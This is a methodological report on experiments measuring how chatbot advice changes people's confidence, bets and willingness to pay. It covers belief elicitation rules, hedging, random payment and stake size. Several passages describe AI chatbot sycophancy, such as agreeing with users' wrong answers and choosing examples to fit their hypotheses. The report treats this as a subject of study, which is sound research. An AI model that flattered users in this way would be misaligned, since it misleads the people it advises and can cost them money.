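A pull towards 50% would hide some of the effect of AI advice. In the urn task, Danz and colleagues estimated that the average report moved about 15% of the way towards 50% when the stated chance was 30% or 70%, and 29% of the way when it was 20% or 80%. If the same held for beliefs about a chatbot's answer, a flattering chat that raised everyone's confidence from 70% to 80% would raise the average report only from 67% to 71%, hiding more than half of the effect.

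Danz and colleagues looked for this sort of damage by repeating a well-known study of gender and competition. When participants did not see the payment details, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women with similar performance did. When participants saw the details, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. This fits the argument, but only 142 people took part in the two versions. The published standard errors are large enough that the 11-point difference between the gaps could be due to chance.

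### Attempts to check the result

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, re-analysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This makes an error in the analysis less likely, but it cannot show whether other participants would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment that would have helped to answer that question, but it ended with eight participants instead of the 140 it planned to recruit at a conference.

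The main contrary evidence comes from Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. They paired participants, had each pair agree on a report, and read the chats for signs of deliberate misreporting. According to Healy's slides, 122 people faced the binarized rule. Ten pairs discussed what the payment calculator showed, but only one of them gave a report that differed from a belief it had stated.

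Individual accuracy was also much higher than in Pittsburgh. When asked the chance of drawing a red marble from 20 marbles, 12 of them red, 96.6% of people answered correctly under the binarized rule, compared with 92.1% of those who saw no payment details. On a question with a correct answer of 50%, the figures were 84.8% and 93.7% respectively. However, these two questions are a weak test of the pull towards the centre, because 50% is already at the centre and 60% is close to it. Danz and colleagues found the most misreporting at 20%, 30%, 70% and 80%.

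Healy also ran an online version with 502 US adults and concludes that his data do not replicate the Pittsburgh result. One possible reason he suggests is that the Pittsburgh students moved a slider, which makes it easy to be slightly off, while his participants typed a number. Another is that the stated probability changed on every screen in Pittsburgh, which may have made the students more easily distracted by the payment information.

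In a further preliminary test, he used the linear rule, under which participants can expect to earn more by exaggerating. Only one of more than 30 participants mentioned this in the chat, and that person's partner dismissed it. Many people seem to report what they believe because a researcher has asked them to, with little regard for the details of the payment rule. If so, the harm that Danz and colleagues feared from clever rules may be smaller than they thought, as may the benefit that the rules' designers hoped for.

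### Comparing the remedies

The simplest response is to withhold the numbers and tell participants only that accurate answers give them the best chance of winning. In the Pittsburgh experiment this produced the fewest false reports, and adding a short description of the procedure did not significantly increase them. Danz and colleagues are still uneasy about this approach, because an incentive is meant to encourage honesty and here people are more honest when they know less about the incentive. Withholding details may also worsen answers to hard questions, and it is often hard to judge whether a chatbot is right. In Healy and Kagel's experiment, participants who saw no details did as well as the others on easy questions but worst on hard ones, perhaps because the details helped people concentrate.

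Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, argues for replacing the quadratic rule and what he calls its "band-aid fixes", including binarization, with a menu of choices like the price list. He and Angela Smith compared the methods in 2016, and Healy reports that participants came closest to the correct probabilities with the list, did somewhat worse when the same mechanism used a randomly drawn number, and did worst under the binarized quadratic rule. This supports the list, but Danz and colleagues point out that its instructions did not explain how each report changed the chance of winning, whereas participants saw a table of how the quadratic rule paid. The list's advantage may therefore come partly from giving people fewer numbers to react to.

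The list is also not clearly easier to understand than the binarized rule. In Healy's online study, when the details were on the decision screen, 92% of participants passed a comprehension test with the list and 86% with the binarized rule. When the details appeared only in the opening instructions, 90% passed with the list and 95% with the binarized rule. Among participants who saw no details, 98% passed.

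Researchers can also ask for a probability without paying for accuracy. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared an unpaid question with the binarized rule and a BDM mechanism. Both paid methods took participants more time and effort without clearly improving accuracy. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than the unpaid question, even among participants who were good with probabilities. The BDM mechanism reduced accuracy less, and participants with better probability skills did better with it. An earlier study, *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021), found no difference in average accuracy between a flat fee and the two paid methods when participants reported probabilities that the researchers had given them.

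These comparisons favour the unpaid question, but reporting a given probability is an unusual task. Participants have no reason to lie about an urn. After a conversation with a chatbot, they might want to look independent-minded, or avoid admitting that a machine had changed their opinion. They may also have to work out what they believe, and an unpaid question gives them no reason to make the effort. Payment could therefore matter more after a chatbot conversation than in the urn tasks.

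Another remedy is to ask for less precision. Dana's venture costs $10 and pays $25 if it succeeds, so on average it is worth backing only if success is more than 40% likely. To check whether her belief justified her choice, a researcher could ask her to choose between "$10 if the venture succeeds" and "$10 with a 40% chance". If she believes that success is 60% likely, the wrong choice lowers her chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which costs her $2 on average. Under the binarized rule, reporting 39% instead of 60% would cost her only about 44 cents. Danz and colleagues recommend coarse questions for this reason. But this choice would not detect a chat that raised her belief from 60% to 80%. To detect that, the researcher would have to choose a cut-off between those two values in advance, such as 70%.

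### A method for short online studies

For a short online study of AI advice, a reasonable default is to pay participants by the price list but ask them for a single number, such as "What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that the chatbot's answer is correct?" The instructions should tell participants that they do best by answering accurately, and explain the list once, with an example. Healy gives similar advice in his online toolbox. He suggests having participants type the number and putting the list in the opening instructions or an optional pop-up window, not on the decision screen. He refers readers to Healy and Leo (2024), in *Belief Elicitation*, for the details.

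The main reason to prefer this design is that the researcher can honestly make the statement about accuracy, which holds for people with any attitude to risk and depends on a weaker assumption than the binarized rule does. Participants can check how the payment works without seeing a set of percentages that can draw their answers towards 50%. The list also gives them no reason to distort their answers. However, the design doesn't guarantee more accurate reports than an unpaid question. If the belief is a secondary measure and participants have little motive to misreport it, an unpaid question is sensible and saves them a minute.

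The layout of the question matters whichever method the researcher uses. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, finds that even under sound incentives, people's reports shift with an uninformative default that the design suggests. An empty box is therefore safer than a slider that starts at 50%, and every group should see the same screen before and after the chat.

A question with a known answer is also useful, such as the chance of drawing red when 16 of 20 marbles are red. If people in every group report about 80%, that is some evidence that the payment method isn't pulling reports towards 50%. If every group reports about 70%, the true effect of the chat on confidence is probably larger than the measured one. If only the group that talked to the chatbot reports 70%, the chat may have changed how people answer probability questions, and the researcher should not treat the whole difference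 between the groups as a change in belief.

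## Measuring confidence with bets and demand for advice with prices

When participants say they are 80% confident, researchers can offer them a bet to find out how much money they would risk on that belief, which the self-report doesn't show. Researchers can also ask participants to pay for the advice, which shows whether people want advice that makes their decisions worse.

### Accepting or refusing a bet

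In the simplest design, the participant accepts or refuses a bet at fixed odds. Suppose a win returns *k* times the stake, including the stake. Someone who cares only about the average payment should accept if they think the chance of winning is above 1/*k*. At even odds, *k* is 2 and the cut-off is 50%. Dana's venture returns $25 on a $10 stake if it wins, so *k* is 2.5 and the cut-off is 40%.

Marcoccia and colleagues included a bet of this kind in their film experiments with money at stake. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the results when the screen repeated these terms at every question. The last two rows follow from the first two.

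| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 41% | 8% |
| Right | 27% | 16% |
| Wrong | 32% | 76% |
| Average payment per question | −0.5 cents | −6.0 cents |

Access to the AI therefore cost 5.5 cents per question, or 33 cents over the six questions, in a study that paid a £0.30 fee. About 3.3 of the 5.5 cents came from people giving wrong answers when they would otherwise have declined to answer, and the other 2.2 came from wrong answers replacing right ones. Counting only right answers would have missed more than half of the loss. The AI was nearly always wrong, so these figures measure the cost of bad advice, not of chatbots in general.

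A single bet shows only whether a person's probability is above or below the cut-off set by the odds, but bets at several odds narrow it down. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) credits Cedric Smith with proposing in 1961 to define a person's probability by the range of odds at which they will bet.

### Choosing how much to stake

Letting participants choose the stake can reveal smaller changes. Suppose Dana can put any part of her $10 into the venture and keep the rest. If she stakes a fraction *s*, she ends up with this share of her endowment:

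1 + (*k* − 1)*s* if the venture succeeds

1 − *s* if it fails

If she believes the chance of success is *p*, she expects 1 + (*pk* − 1)*s* on average. This amount changes at a constant rate as *s* increases, so a risk-neutral person stakes everything if *pk* is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1.

Someone with logarithmic utility, who values every doubling of their money equally, instead maximises

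*p* ln[1 + (*k* − 1)*s*] + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*)

Setting the slope to zero gives

*p*(*k* − 1) / [1 + (*k* − 1)*s*] = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *s*)

and solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*pk* − 1) / (*k* − 1)

when *pk* is above 1. Otherwise the best stake is zero. Gamblers know this formula as the Kelly criterion.

If Dana has logarithmic utility and *k* = 2.5, a chat that raises her belief from 60% to 80% raises her stake from one third of her $10 endowment (0.5/1.5, or $3.33) to two thirds (1/1.5, or $6.67). The true chance of success is 30%, so each dollar staked returns 75 cents on average, and the extra $3.33 loses 83 cents, or about 8% of the endowment. A risk-neutral person with the same two beliefs would have staked all $10 both before and after the chat, so the distortion would not have changed the bet.

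Batista and Griffiths explain how a chat could raise confidence like this even in someone who reasons perfectly well. If a chatbot picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis and the user takes them for independent evidence, each example makes the user more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

The loss depends heavily on the true chance of winning. If 45% of ventures succeeded, each dollar staked would return $1.125 on average, and the overconfident Dana would gain an average of 42 cents from her extra stake. But she would be worse off by her own logarithmic valuation. Staking a third would be worth the same to her as a certain $9.60, while staking two thirds would be worth only $7.47. The chat would have made her richer on average by getting her to take a risk she would have refused had she known the odds. Researchers can avoid this conflict by using a bet that loses money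 on average, because every extra dollar staked is then a mistake for both risk-neutral and risk-averse people.

Real participants are unlikely to follow the formula closely. It treats the $10 as all the money Dana has. If she also counted $20 in her purse, then under the formula she would stake a third of $30, which is the whole $10, before getting any advice from the chatbot.

### Separating belief from appetite for risk

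A stake shows costly overconfidence directly, because it is the money the person will lose if they are wrong, but it is an ambiguous measure of belief. Someone with square-root utility who is 60% sure would stake 62% of the endowment, almost as much as Dana, who has logarithmic utility, stakes when she is 80% sure. A cheerful chatbot could double Dana's stake by making her more willing to take risks, even if her confidence didn't change. She would lose the same amount as if greater confidence had doubled her stake, but telling her the true odds might do less to prevent the loss.

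Asking for the price of a bet has the same weakness, because the answer depends on a person's attitude to risk as well as their belief. Schlag and colleagues describe a method in which people state what they would pay for a ticket that yields a prize if an event occurs. A risk-neutral person who is 60% sure of the event would pay $6 for a ticket with a $10 prize, but someone with square-root utility and the same belief would pay only $3.60.

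A researcher can separate belief from appetite for risk by offering the same people the same bet with known odds. After the chat, Dana also decides how much of $10 to stake on drawing a red ball from a bag in which 60 of 100 balls are red, and from another in which 80 are red. Drawing red returns 2.5 times the stake, the same return as when the venture succeeds. The computer pays out only one of the three bets, chosen at random.

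| Case | Venture | 60% bag | 80% bag | Belief in the venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chat made Dana surer | $6.67 | $3.33 | $6.67 | 80% |
| The chat made Dana bolder | $6.67 | $6.67 | $9.53 | 60% |

The researcher infers the participant's belief by finding the bag on which she stakes the same amount as on the venture. This method doesn't require a formula for her utility. The Holt–Laury list, which Healy describes, is a more common measure of risk attitudes. Participants choose between a safer lottery paying $2 or $1.60 and a riskier one paying $3.85 or $0.10, as the chance of the higher prize in each rises from 10% to 100%. The point at which they switch to the riskier lottery shows their tolerance for risk, but the researcher has to assume a utility formula to correct a stake with it.

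Participants also have to believe the stated odds, which they may not if the bag exists only on a screen. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) generalises a test by Frank Ramsey. People who don't mind which ticket in a lottery carries the prize must consider every ticket equally likely to win, whatever their attitude to risk. An experimenter could therefore check whether participants believe the odds by asking if they would pay to change their ticket number.

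Dana knows the odds for a bag she trusts, but nobody has told her the venture's odds. If she dislikes unknown odds and the chat eases that discomfort, she will stake more on the venture relative to the bags, just as she would if she had become more confident of success. A separate bet against the venture helps distinguish these causes. Higher confidence in success should reduce her stake on failure, whereas greater comfort with unknown odds should increase her stakes on both success and failure. If the researcher needs to measure only her belief, a matching probability is simpler.

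### When a bet is unsuitable

Like other paid measures, a bet needs a verifiable outcome, so it cannot be used for questions such as whether someone was right to leave a partner. Researchers should screen for gambling problems before the study and avoid offering betting tasks to people who have them. An unpaid probability question is safer for this group than a price list, which still involves lotteries.

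Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, can lead people to refuse a bet even when they think they will probably win. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily should accept an even bet only if their chance of winning is above two thirds. In the film experiments, a participant who was 60% sure might therefore have declined to answer. Bets with known odds can correct for this if they involve the same possible losses as the main bet. The Holt–Laury list has no losses among its outcomes, so it cannot make this correction.

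Participants also make simpler mistakes when the odds are unfamiliar. "Pays 2.5 times your stake" could mean that a $4 bet returns $10 in total, or $10 plus the original $4. It is safer to show the two possible final balances in dollars and update them as the participant changes the stake.

### What people will pay for advice

People may keep using a chatbot whose advice loses them money, either because they don't notice the loss or because they like the advice. Researchers therefore need to measure demand for the advice separately from the harm it does. They can do this by finding the most people would pay for it, usually with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) procedure.

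Suppose Dana can buy a chat before she invests, and says she would pay at most 40 cents. The computer draws a price between zero and $1. If the price is 40 cents or less, she pays that price and gets the chat. Otherwise she keeps her money and decides alone. Her bid affects whether she buys but not how much she pays, so, as with matching probabilities, she has no reason to misstate what the chat is worth to her. Bidding too high could make her overpay, and bidding too low could make her miss a chat worth more to her than its price.

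The same procedure measures demand for using a chatbot again if people bid after a first conversation. The researcher can measure how much people want to avoid advice by making the chat the default and selling the right to skip it. The researcher can also present the bid as a price list. In Healy's version, nobody owns the item beforehand, which presumably avoids people's tendency to ask more for something they already have than they would pay to get it.

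A researcher can learn about harm from the bid by comparing it with the advice's measured value, which is the average payoff with the advice minus the average payoff without it. In the earlier invented run of Dana's experiment, people earned $8.50 without advice, $8.75 with the sycophantic chatbot and $9.25 with a less sycophantic one. Suppose they bid as follows.

| | Sycophantic chatbot | Less sycophantic chatbot |
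|---|---|---|
| Average bid | 40 cents | 30 cents |
| Measured value | 25 cents | 75 cents |

People would be bidding 10 cents more for advice worth 50 cents less. If they bid for advice with a negative measured value, they would be offering to pay for something that loses them money.

Such bids aren't necessarily mistakes, since people may enjoy the conversation or the company. To test this, researchers can tell a random half of participants the measured values before they bid. If the extra 10 cents disappears in that group, people had misjudged the advice. If it remains, they probably like being agreed with and are willing to pay for it.

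The random price also lets researchers test whether the advice harms the people who want it most. Among people who bid 40 cents, chance alone determines who draws a price low enough to get the chat, so researchers can compare the decisions of those who got it with the decisions of those who did not. This comparison takes a large sample, and it leaves out people who bid too little to ever get the chat, unless the researcher gives some chats away at random.

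### Bids in recent experiments

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) collected real BDM bids from 577 US adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, writing the prompts themselves and earning 50 cents for each success. The last column shows the average earnings per use if the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen.

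| Errors seen | Average bid | 50 cents × success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Bids fell by 6 cents while the benchmark fell by 20. None of the groups clearly overpaid, and people had good reasons to bid below the benchmark, including the effort of writing a prompt. They could also sensibly avoid extrapolating fully from ten attempts. Still, if bids respond this weakly to errors people have seen, they may respond even less to errors that a flattering chatbot conceals.

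There is little evidence on how much people would pay for sycophancy. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to bid up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each of four chatbots they had talked to. Bids were $0.33 and $0.43 higher for the two models fine-tuned on people's preferences than for the standard model. The fine-tuned models were more sycophantic, but they also gave longer and more specific answers, and specificity predicted participants' ratings more strongly than sycophancy did, so the higher bids don't measure what people would pay for sycophancy alone. The researchers never sold any subscriptions, as participants learned at the end. Participants who correctly answered test questions about what a winning bidder pays tended to bid less, but adjusting for this did not change the differences in bids between models.

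Unpaid and paid measures of demand may give opposite results. Cheng and colleagues found that people said they were more likely to return to a sycophantic adviser, but in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a more sycophantic chatbot slightly lowered demand for using the same model again.

Users' bids for an answer could depend heavily on what they learn about its accuracy beforehand. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its chatbot to look reliable and gains nothing directly from agreement. If users check every answer equally often, the company does best by making answers bolder than the evidence warrants. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often, it does best by moving some answers towards what users already believe, because users check those answers less. In such a market, the price of advice could be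 high because users haven't looked for its errors.

### The registered study of supply and demand

Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*) registered an experiment in May 2026 that addresses this problem by varying when participants learn the correct answers. They planned to have 800 US adults answer 40 multiple-choice questions. On 30 of these, participants would give their own answer, see an AI response, estimate how likely the AI is to be correct, with payment for accuracy, and rate the response from zero to five stars.

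The study gives ratings consequences by using a method called "incentivized resume rating". In its original use, employers rated invented CVs and then received real candidates who matched their ratings, so they had a reason to rate honestly. In this study, participants rate answers by how much they would like an AI assistant to give them, and the researchers also measure how much participants are willing to pay for an AI that fits those ratings.

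Half the participants answer English and maths questions, and the other half answer questions about US demographic groups that people often get wrong. Half learn the correct answer before rating the AI, and the other half learn it afterwards. The researchers also vary how often the AI agrees with a participant who is wrong, while keeping its accuracy almost constant.

| When the participant is wrong, the AI gives | High agreement | Low agreement |
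|---|---|---|
| The participant's wrong answer | 45% | 25% |
| The correct answer | 44% | 47% |
| Another wrong answer | 11% | 28% |

When the participant is right, the AI agrees 75% of the time in both versions. The key comparison is between wrong answers that agree with the participant and wrong answers that don't. If people rate the agreeing answers higher even after learning that both kinds are wrong, they like agreement for its own sake. If they rate them higher only before learning the truth, they were probably mistaking agreement for accuracy.

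The design would not measure decision harm in the sense used here, because participants answer each question before they see the AI's response. The closest outcome is calibration error, the gap between how many of ten final questions people expect to get right and how many they actually get right. A researcher could compare the price people pay with that gap, but not with money lost through bad advice. The registry entry, last updated on 6 May 2026, lists the study as in development, and no results had appeared by early December.

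## Paying for several decisions without inviting hedging

Researchers studying advice often ask each participant for a choice, a probability and a second answer after the chat. If they pay for all three, participants can hedge by using one answer to offset a possible loss on another. The answers are then poor evidence of what participants believe, even if each payment rule is sound on its own.

### Insuring a risky choice with a cautious forecast

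Suppose Dana thinks her venture has a 60% chance of success and values money by its square root. If the venture were her only source of payment, she would keep her $10, because √10 ≈ 3.16 is more than 0.6 × √25 = 3. Now suppose the researcher also pays her up to $10, by the quadratic rule, for her stated probability of success. The table shows her total payment from both tasks.

| What Dana does | If the venture succeeds | If it fails | Average |
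|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the $10, reports 59% | $18.32 | $16.52 | $17.60 |
| Invests, reports 60% | $33.40 | $6.40 | $22.60 |
| Invests, reports 43% | $31.75 | $8.15 | $22.31 |

By her own valuation, Dana does best by investing and reporting 43%. Compared with an honest forecast, the low report costs her 29 cents on average but pays $1.75 more if the venture fails. If she were paid only for the forecast, risk aversion would lower her report only to 57.5%, so most of the distortion comes from hedging. The forecast money also cushions a failure, which leads her to make an investment she would otherwise refuse. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) warn of both effects in *Belief elicitation in experiments*.

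A price list does not solve this problem, because a $10 prize means less to Dana if the venture has succeeded and she already has $25. Once she has invested, her matching probability *m* satisfies

0.6 × (√35 − √25) = *m* × [0.6 × (√35 − √25) + 0.4 × √10]

which gives *m* ≈ 0.30. If she had kept her $10, it would have been 0.60. A chat that pushed Dana into investing without changing her belief would therefore appear to have halved her confidence.

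### Switching answers without being persuaded

Studies of advice often ask the same question before and after the chat, which gives participants another way to hedge. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the researcher pays £2 each time the participant gives the right one. A participant who thinks both answers are equally likely picks the first. After the chat, they can keep it and get either £4 or nothing, or switch and get £2 for certain. A risk-averse person switches. If the chatbot happened to argue for the second answer, the researcher will record the switch as persuasion, although the participant's belief didn't change.

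This can happen even when the participant leans towards the first answer. With square-root utility, keeping the first answer is worth 2*p*, where *p* is the participant's belief that it is right, and switching is worth √2 ≈ 1.41. The participant therefore switches whenever *p* is below about 71%. Someone who is 60% sure gives up £0.40 on average by switching.

A control group that answers twice without a chat would reveal some of this false influence, but subtracting its switching rate does not always remove the bias. Suppose everyone starts out 60% sure and a flattering chat raises them to 80%. The control group hedges by switching answers and the flattered group does not, so the chatbot appears to have stopped people from changing their minds, even though neither group would have switched without the double payment.

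### How often people hedge

Blanco and colleagues tested for hedging by paying some participants for both their choice and their forecast, and others for only one of the two, selected at random. The second group earned twice as much for the task that counted, so the average incentives were equal.

In their first experiment, 60 students in London played a game about trust. A player could take a safe payment of 10 units or trust a partner, which paid 14 if the partner cooperated and 7 if not. Players also guessed how many of nine other people would cooperate. A hedger would trust the partner and guess low. Of the 30 people paid for both tasks, 16 chose to trust, compared with 17 of the 30 in the other group. Among those who trusted, the average guesses were 6.13 and 6.18, respectively. Nobody mentioned hedging in the questionnaire afterwards. But with groups this small, the experiment could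 reliably detect only a difference of about 36 percentage points in trust, and people had little to gain from hedging in this game.

The second experiment, in Copenhagen, made the opportunity to hedge much more obvious. Two players each chose X or Y and earned 14 or 16 units if their choices differed, but nothing if they matched. Each could also earn up to 15 units by guessing the partner's choice and saying how sure they were. A player who chose X and confidently guessed that the partner would also choose X was guaranteed 15 or 16 units, about $18.

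| | Both tasks paid | One task paid at random |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 74 |
| Gave answers that looked like hedging | 13 (32.5%) | 12 (16.2%) |
| Gave such answers and described the hedge afterwards | 11 | 0 |

The difference in the second row is borderline statistically significant, but the explanations make it more convincing. They also show that the choices understate the effect of double payment. Some people described the hedge but declined it because they preferred the gamble. Others expected their partner to hedge and chose their own answer accordingly, which complicates games but doesn't apply to someone deciding alone after a chat.

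In *Eliciting Beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2010; journal version 2013) offered payments that were large by local standards. This is the experiment mentioned earlier with 30 events of known probability. In it, 301 current or former university students in Burkina Faso reported probabilities for outcomes of two dice. In most of the seven groups, the quadratic rule paid up to 4,000 CFA francs (about $9), roughly a tenth of a graduate's monthly starting salary. Two of these groups also received 2,000 francs that they could bet on each event. A winning bet returned twice the stake in one group and four times in the other.

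In theory, this combination can make the forecast useless. Over a range of beliefs, a risk-averse participant does best to keep reporting the same probability, 50% in the first group and 25% in the second, and to change only the size of the bet as their belief changes. Real participants did not go that far, but they bet heavily on likely events while reporting lower probabilities for them than people who could not bet. Reports for likely events were lowest where the bets paid most. Since the dice fixed the true probabilities, a change in belief is unlikely to explain the lower reports.

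In this experiment, a random draw decided which of the 30 events counted, but participants were paid for both their bet and their forecast on that event. Selecting an event at random therefore does not prevent participants from hedging between their bet and their forecast on the same event.

Together, the experiments suggest that many people miss a hedge that is small or hard to see, and that a sizeable minority use one that is obvious. The hedge is obvious in a before-and-after question, because the participant has just given one answer and only has to pick the other.

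### Why paying for one decision works

The standard remedy is to pay for one randomly chosen decision. In the £2 example, the researcher can toss a coin to select the first or second answer, then pay £4 if that answer is correct. Someone who is 60% sure of their first answer has a 60% chance of £4 if they keep it. If they switch, their chance is ½ × 60% + ½ × 40% = 50%. Both options offer the same prize, so keeping the answer they believe is better whatever their attitude to risk. Dana can no longer use her forecast to cover a failed venture, because she never receives both payments.

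Healy sets out the general condition for truthful answers, which he proved with Yaron Azrieli and Christopher Chambers in 2018. An untruthful answer gives the participant something they like less than a truthful answer would if the draw selects that decision, and changes nothing otherwise. Truthful answers are therefore best for anyone who never prefers a set of answers that is worse for some draws and better for none. Economists call this condition monotonicity, and a price list relies on it too.

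Paying for every decision requires a different assumption, that a person's favourite combination of payments consists of their favourite option from each decision. This assumption often fails when the options involve risk. In an example from Ohio State University, someone who dislikes risk picks a stock over a treasury bill in each of several choices, because the resulting portfolio of stocks may be quite safe.

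Monotonicity can also fail. Healy worries mainly about choices that affect several people, where participants may care about giving everyone a fair chance, and choices that appear together or repeat. In the price-list experiment by Healy and Alexander Brown, 52% of people who saw the whole list took the risky option in one row when a random row counted for payment, compared with 70% when only that row counted. When each row had its own screen, the figures were 59% and 56%. Repetition is harder to avoid in advice research because a before-and-after design asks the same question twice. Such studies therefore still need a control group that answers twice, even with random payment.

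Some people also hedge against the random draw that decides which task is paid. Four participants in Blanco and colleagues' main random-payment groups said they wanted to be right in exactly one task, which guaranteed them a 50% chance of winning however their partner behaved. Healy and Samantha Stelnicki looked for a similar motive in choices between jars with known and unknown contents. They found that only about 2% of people both made the choices a hedger would make and described their chances as a hedger would.

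Calford and Chakraborty (2025) ran a broader test in *Validated RIS* that gives more reason for caution about random payment. They had 1,003 people make a series of choices online under random payment, then repeat one question. Some participants knew that this last answer alone would determine their earnings. Random payment had distorted answers to two of the four questions tested, and the relationship between answers in five of the six pairs. For one pair of gambles, 59% of people appeared to choose consistently under random payment, compared with 69% after correction. Hedging may not explain these distortions, and earlier experiments on random payment had mixed results. Advice researchers could add the same check to their own studies with one extra question.

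### What random payment costs

If a right answer is worth $1 and only one of ten questions is paid, each right answer is worth 10 cents on average, which gives participants less reason to think hard. The researcher can restore the average by raising the prize.

| Rule for ten questions | Payment for a right answer that counts | Average value of each right answer | Can two answers insure each other? |
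|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for all ten | $1 | $1 | Yes |
| Pay for two at random | $5 | $1 | Rarely, as any given pair counts together 1 time in 45 |
| Pay for one at random | $10 | $1 | No |
| Pay for one, same prize as before | $1 | 10 cents | No |

The first three rules cost the researcher the same on average, but the fewer questions count, the more earnings depend on luck. Paying for two is a compromise that leaves a weak incentive to hedge. Paying for every decision remains popular. In a 2011 survey that Healy cites, 56% of experiments did so, 25% paid for one decision at random and 13% paid for some.

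A before-and-after study with ten unrelated questions can usually prevent hedging by tossing a coin for each question and paying for either the first or the second answer. Participants then have no reason to switch from a favoured answer, because the two answers to a question never both count. This halves the expected stake, whereas paying for a single answer from the whole session would cut it to a twentieth. Paying for a single answer is safer, however, if the answer to one question affects the likely answer to another.

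Researchers can also pay for a forecast about a different venture from the one Dana invested in, but this only weakens the hedge. Dana does not know the success rate in the file, and if it is low, both ventures will probably fail. Paying very little for the forecast also leaves some incentive to hedge, while paying nothing removes the financial motive but leaves the other weaknesses of unpaid answers. With random payment, telling participants plainly that a good result in one task can't make up for a bad result in another also helps, although the 48 people to whom Blanco and colleagues explained this gave hedging-like answers about as often as the 26 who had random payment without the explanation.

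### Six appeals and one bonus

A related problem arises when several options draw on the same money. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed each participant six short appeals from cancer charities on one page, three written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and three by people. Participants could divide a 10-cent bonus among the six charities and themselves.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
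|---|---|---|
| Participants | 658 | 642 |
| Human writers | Students and graduates trained in behavioural science | Members of the US public, with prizes for the best appeals |
| Average share of the bonus given to each AI appeal | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| Average share given to each human appeal | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| Average total donation | 8.1 cents | 7.1 cents |

The AI's appeals raised significantly more in both experiments, but only by 0.15 cents per appeal in the first and 0.28 cents in the second. A cent that goes to one charity also cannot go to another. For example, a participant might plan to give away 8 cents whatever the appeals said. If this person found the AI's appeals slightly more attractive, they might give 4.3 cents to those and 3.7 to the human appeals. The AI's appeals would raise 0.6 cents more, but the total given would still be 8 cents. The experiments therefore show that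 the AI's appeals won a larger share of a fixed budget, not that they made people more generous.

Because the six donations depended on one another, Caffier and colleagues re-analysed them as shares of each person's total. They found the same pattern, with 52.7% of donated money going to the AI's appeals in the first experiment and 55.3% in the second. They also checked whether people ran out of money as they moved down the page, and found a slight decline in the first experiment that barely changed the comparison. These checks support the ranking of the appeals, but we can't tell from them whether the AI's appeals changed total giving, because no group saw only human appeals. The researchers also acknowledge that showing all six appeals on one page may have encouraged people to compare them.

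To measure the effect on total giving, a researcher can show each person one randomly chosen appeal with a bonus, but this requires many more participants. Alternatively, the researcher can show each person all six appeals on separate screens, with a fresh bonus for each, and carry out one randomly chosen decision. The bonus would have to rise from 10 to 60 cents to keep 10 cents at stake in each decision on average. An earlier appeal could still affect the response to a later one, so the order should vary.

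### Signs of hedging in a published design

- Participants earn money from a choice and from a forecast about the same event.
- Answers given before and after the advice both count towards payment.
- A random draw selects a question, but participants are paid for every answer to it.
- Several options compete for one bonus, and the study reports the result as an increase in giving or spending.
- People take the risky option but forecast that it will fail, or switch answers while still rating their first answer as more likely.
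- People who answer twice without advice switch about as often as people who receive it.
- Participants' written comments mention "playing safe" or "covering both".

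## Setting the stakes

A participant can earn a good deal from a study and still have little at stake in its decisions. In the fund experiment, investors earned a few pounds, but picking the wrong fund cost them only pennies. A bigger participation fee would not have raised the stakes, because the fee does not depend on the choice.

Economists want payments to achieve "dominance", which means outweighing a participant's other motives, such as getting the study over with. Cox and Sadiraj discuss choosing payoff levels for this purpose in *Incentives*. The amount a mistake costs the participant, not the total payment, has to outweigh those motives.

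### Mistakes that cost almost nothing

The classic dispute about small stakes concerned auctions. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Experimenters kept finding that people bid more than theory predicts for risk-neutral bidders. Harrison's *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* (1989) argued that researchers should judge such behaviour by how much expected payoff people lose, not by how far their bids are from the predicted ones. He concluded that the evidence, judged this way, was too weak to reject the theory.

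An invented auction shows why the measure matters. Four people bid for an item that each privately values at somewhere between $0 and $10, with every amount equally likely. In theory, risk-neutral bidders each bid three quarters of their value, so someone who values the item at $5 bids $3.75. That bid wins if the other three values are all below $5, which gives an expected profit of

0.5³ × $1.25 ≈ 15.6 cents

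If the same person bids $4.25 and the others follow the theory, the expected profit is

(4.25 / 7.5)³ × $0.75 ≈ 13.6 cents

Suppose a bid is 50 cents too high, but the error costs the bidder only 2 cents. Payoffs like these are "flat" around the best choice, meaning that nearby choices earn almost as much. If avoiding the effort of working out the best bid is worth more than 2 cents to the bidder, a rough guess is reasonable, and researchers can learn little from it about whether the bidder could have done better.

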